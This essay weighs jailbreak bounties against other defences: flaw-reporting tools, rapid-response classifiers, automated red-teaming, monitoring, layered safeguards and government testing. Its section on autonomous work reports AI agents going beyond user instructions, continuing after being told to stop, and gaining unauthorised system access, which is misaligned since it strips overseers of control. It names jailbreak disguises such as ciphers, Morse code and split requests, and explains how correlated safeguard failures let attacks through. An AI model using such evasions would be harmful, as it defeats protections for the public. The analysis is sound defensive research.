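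A shared clearinghouse would give finders a reply, an independent grade and a date after which they could speak publicly. If many false reports came in, one team could check them instead of ten. But developers would have to pay for the clearinghouse and accept its judgement. Deadlines are also harder to set for jailbreaks than for software flaws. If no fix exists after 90 days, publishing the method helps attackers, while repeatedly extending the deadline keeps the jailbreak secret indefinitely. The clearinghouse could instead publish the jailbreak's existence and severity on time and withhold the method.

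Coordinated flaw reporting has moved forward slowly. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarised a proposal by 34 authors for legal protection, standard reports and shared infrastructure. Myers reported in an article for Stanford University that the team planned a prototype website and was talking to partners about piloting a Disclosure Coordination Center.

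The reporting tool FLARE-AI followed on 1 July 2026. The person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool refers the person to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. Other reports require only six answers, with up to 30 fields available for more detail. The tool then produces a standard machine-readable file and a list of suggested recipients. By default it keeps no copy, which avoids creating a central store of unfixed weaknesses that attackers could steal.

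One possible recipient is CERT/CC, whose experts will review each report and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. This review matters because a tool that sends real reports to dozens of organisations can also send them false ones.

At release, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers had tried early versions by filing flaws they had already found, which helped the developers improve the form, but nobody had measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. It also doesn't pay finders, protect them from lawsuits or oblige a company to respond. *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026) describes a partly competing framework for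 sharing reports, which a group that includes Nvidia proposed in August for security incidents involving AI agents.

The US government also plans a clearinghouse, under the executive order of 2 June 2026. Carnegie Mellon describes the federal aim as better coordination of "AI vulnerability discovery, validation and remediation", and sees FLARE-AI and CERT/CC as possible parts of that effort. The phrase could refer to weaknesses in AI models or to flaws that AI finds in other software. A clearinghouse for flaws in other software might help maintainers who now get more reports than they can handle, but it would not give people who find jailbreaks a new place to report them.

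## Whether other measures could replace a bounty

Google pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI products, but not for jailbreaks, which it says take long, cross-disciplinary work to fix. If Google is right, the pledge's remedy is the wrong one, even though weaknesses remain after good testing and outsiders can find them.

In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) give Google's case for the feedback buttons inside its products. The buttons record details such as the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose a problem and retrain the model. Google's reward programme, by contrast, is meant to bring in reports of security flaws and abuse and pay for them promptly, according to a company statement quoted by SecurityWeek.

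Details matter in a report because a jailbreak may work on one version of a model and fail on the next. A bounty form can have fields for the version and the full conversation, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that feedback buttons leave no room to explain the method. Google also has a form for legal complaints, with a notice that submitting it does not guarantee any action.

Feedback buttons have one clear advantage over a bounty, which is that anyone who gets a bad answer can use them without applying to a programme or knowing what a jailbreak is. For a common failure such as flattery, thousands of vague complaints may be more useful than one expert report. But someone who has spent 30 hours developing a universal jailbreak needs somewhere to send the method.

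### Blocking a class of attacks from a few examples

The best evidence against Google's claim about slow fixes comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). The researchers assumed that some attacks would always succeed, and asked how quickly a developer could recover. They gave the defence a few successful examples of each of six known jailbreak methods. Another model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per method, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers used these to retrain a classifier that reads incoming prompts.

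With one example of each method, the best defence cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6 per cent, and of altered versions by 93.6 per cent. In one altered version, a classifier trained on requests in a Caesar cipher or ASCII code had to recognise requests in Morse code. About 12 per cent of attacks succeeded without the imitations, and 1.3 per cent with them. The classifier refused only slightly more ordinary requests than before.

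Those tests used published attacks on older models, but a commercial system has since produced similar results. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Sangfor updates the classifier it sells to protect other firms' models. The system adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, while the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Over two months, 15 new threats appeared, including harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, and the system dealt with 14 of them without engineers having to take over.

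Google is therefore wrong if it means that every fix takes a long time. But it is harder to block an attack without also blocking innocent users. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retraining it to allow more harmless research, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, which is much closer to the work Google describes. A developer may be able to stop an attack within days and then need weeks to keep the fix from blocking too many harmless requests.

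Fast repair also depends on somebody finding the attack. Sangfor's staff have to supply at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak technique, which they collect from customers, their own red-team exercises, recent papers and security forums. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that detected 3.3 per cent of attacks at first and 80 per cent after processing about 90 hostile prompts. It looks for new attacks in research papers and in prompts that people have already used, so it benefits from outsiders' discoveries without paying for them. Peng and colleagues themselves suggest bounties for learning of jailbreaks in time. The research cited against Google therefore makes early reports more valuable, but offers no way to get them other than bounties.

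### Automated search after release

A developer can also keep searching for attacks itself. OpenAI said at the launch of GPT-5.6 that its automated red-teaming, which had already used 700,000 GPU hours, would run continuously while the model was in use. It has since described GPT-Red, an attacking model that is particularly good at prompt injection and discovers new strategies through self-play, training in which models improve by competing with each other. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that they no longer worked.

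*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared automated and manual search on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The automated system starts with a curated set of prompts and has a language model write variations. It keeps those that come closer to causing a failure or use a new approach, and discards near-duplicates. With equal numbers of queries, the system found 47 weaknesses that experts confirmed, while three safety specialists working by hand found 12. An earlier automated method found 23, and a collection of standard attack templates found 18.

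The equal budgets make this result more impressive, because a machine's usual advantage is sending far more queries than a person can. But the study covers only three specialists and one fairly small model, without the classifiers that protect a commercial product. The researchers also designed their system to cover the same six categories in which they counted weaknesses. Some of the findings are debatable. Under "data exfiltration", for example, they counted realistic personal details that the model may have invented.

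The totals don't show whether the system also found the 12 weaknesses the specialists found. If it missed six of them, a developer that replaced the specialists with the system would miss those six, however many others the system found.

More searching by the same system added little, as with Böhme's fuzzer. When the researchers raised the limit on attack prompts from 1,000 to 2,000, the number of weaknesses found rose from 47 to 49, and with no limit it reached 52. Wei and colleagues recommend automated search as a complement to fixed benchmarks, and say it still needs human review.

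### The same tools in outsiders' hands

Outsiders can use automated search as well. In the Nvidia paper *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to write attacks for any goal a user describes in ordinary language. A larger model turns the goal into specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a marking scheme. During training, the small model earned a high reward only if its attack worked. Its attacks improved even for goals it had not seen in training, but the targets were small open models that are probably much easier to break than GPT-6 Astra.

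Outsiders are unlikely to have more computing power than the developer. Even at a dollar per GPU hour, OpenAI's search of GPT-5.6 would have cost 14 times the $50,000 top reward in its Bio Bounty. A bounty hunter who runs a smaller version of the developer's search therefore adds little.

But someone still has to decide what the search should look for. Even a tool that can search for any behavior would not have found GPT-4o's flattery unless someone had thought to have it look for flattery. Outside experts did better than OpenAI's automated search on one recent model, GPT-5.6, but not on another, GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear from these results whether people or machines search better.

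Cheaper tools could also ease the shortage of people able to test leading models, which worries Fredrikson at Gray Swan. A lawyer with an unusual idea might be able to try it without writing software. But the same tools would help criminals, and would probably add to the false reports that already overwhelm some software bounties.

### Monitoring real use

Monitoring for exploitation can reveal weaknesses that nobody reports. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why the company began storing traffic for 30 days with Fable 5. The most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange separately and then deletes it may miss it. Stored records therefore offer some protection against the tactic Glukhov and colleagues described, in which users split a harmful request across conversations.

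Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to let Anthropic keep their data. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative, due to roll out in stages from autumn 2026. It lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, where automated systems scan them and send any warnings to the customer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

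This extra privacy makes monitoring a weaker substitute for a bounty. OpenAI may learn from a warning that someone is attempting a cyberattack, but it can't see how they got past the safeguards unless the customer shares the conversation. A good bounty report explains the method. Letting customers review their own warnings makes more sense if a thief has stolen an employee's password than if the customer is the one misusing the model.

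Monitoring can find a weakness only after someone has exploited it, and sometimes one case is not enough. Sangfor's system alerts staff to a new kind of harmful content only after grouping at least 30 similar conversations. That delay may be acceptable for gambling advice, but not for instructions for a nerve agent. Peng and colleagues also warn against relying on rapid repair alone when a single answer could cause serious harm.

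### Failures during long autonomous work

Monitoring is much better than a bounty at finding some failures of AI agents. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks, although it still did so rarely. OpenAI's post on data retention gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop. Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. A bounty that pays for answers to a list of forbidden questions does not reward people for discovering such behaviour.

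OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers harmful actions by agents, but it normally requires a problem to be consistently reproducible. Suppose an agent exceeds its instructions in one of every 200 eight-hour tasks. An outsider would need an average of 1,600 hours of running time to see this once, and many more to show it was not a fluke. If customers ran 10,000 such tasks a day, the developer would have about 50 cases a day to study, provided its monitoring detected them.

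Automated red-teaming can find some of these failures before release. Wei and colleagues looked for tool misuse and cheating on task scoring, but they left longer agent tasks involving browsing, files and other software to future work. For now, a developer may do better to pay outsiders by the hour and cover their computing costs than to offer a prize for a failure those outsiders might never find.

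### Layered safeguards and restricted access

Other measures reduce the harm a weakness can do, but they don't find the weakness. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to refuse harmful requests, uses classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity, scans some conversations as they happen, and looks for suspicious patterns across conversations. It reasons that severe harm requires several steps to succeed, so an attacker who gets past one barrier may still fail at the next.

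How much the layers help depends on whether they fail together. If each of three layers misses one attack in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three miss the same attacks because the same disguise fools them, one in ten still gets through. A developer can't tell how much the failures overlap by testing each layer separately, so somebody has to attack the complete system. Anthropic's bounty pays people to attack the model together with its classifiers, so it partly tests whether those layers fail together.

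Stronger layers also affect more innocent users. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. Because they also interfere with harmless work, users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

Restricted access keeps a model's most dangerous abilities from most attackers. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to trusted organisations, and OpenAI reserves GPT-5.6's most sensitive abilities in hacking and biology for trusted defenders. But restricting access also leaves fewer people to notice a weakness, and a good enough jailbreak of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, would undo the restriction. A staged release, which begins with a small group and expands, can at least give the developer time to fix what early users find.

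### Testing by governments and contracted experts

Invited experts can get far more access than a company would give a stranger. For tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off individual safeguards so the institute could examine others separately.

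Repairs can be quick too. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and demonstrated an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. However, a jailbreak may take longer to fix than these flaws in a product's security.

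After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised the US government early access to models, computing power for tests, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. For the worst harms, government testing is the strongest alternative to a bounty, since the testers have expertise, inside information and a salary that doesn't depend on finding anything. But they concentrate on national security, so they are unlikely to spend a month studying how a chatbot flatters lonely people. There are also too few of them to try every approach. Fable 5's invited testers, for instance, missed the "fix this code" bypass that Amazon's researchers found.

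### How the measures compare

The table rates each measure based on the evidence above. The ratings are judgements, and the speed ratings assume that the developer wants to fix the weakness.

| Measure | Independence from the developer | Variety of searchers | Speed of repair | Risk of leaking the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback buttons | Users are independent, but the developer decides what to do | Very high | Slow if the report lacks the method | Low, unless an ignored user posts it online |
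| Automated red-teaming by the developer | None | Low | Fast | Low |
| Monitoring | Low | High, including real attackers | Fast, but only after misuse starts | An attacker already knows it |
| Layered safeguards | Low | None, as they don't search | Allow more time for repair | None added |
| Restricted access | Low | Low | Allows more time for repair | Low |
| Government or contracted testing | Moderate, as the developer grants access | Low to moderate | Fast for some flaws | Low |
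| Bounty | Moderate, as the developer sets the rules and grades reports | High if open, lower if by application | Slower, because of triage | Moderate, reduced by secrecy agreements |

In each column, some other measure does better than a bounty, but a bounty can attract many kinds of people and get a full description of the method from them, ideally before anyone has used it to do harm. Feedback buttons reach more people but collect less information. Government testers write excellent reports, but there are few of them.

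The case for a bounty is therefore weakest for biological weapons, where companies currently offer the most money for jailbreaks. Government experts and automated search test for many of the same weaknesses with less risk of a leak, and requiring participants to apply removes some of the variety that a bounty is supposed to add. A bounty would be more useful for finding harms that the developer has not thought to list, but no major programme clearly pays for those.

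Most of these measures stop working once people have downloaded a copy of an open-weight model, so any bounty for such a model should run before release.

Companies would save little by dropping the bounty for models they run themselves. Anthropic paid participants $95,000 in its 2024 round, less than a seventh of what OpenAI's automated search of GPT-5.6 would have cost at a dollar per GPU hour.
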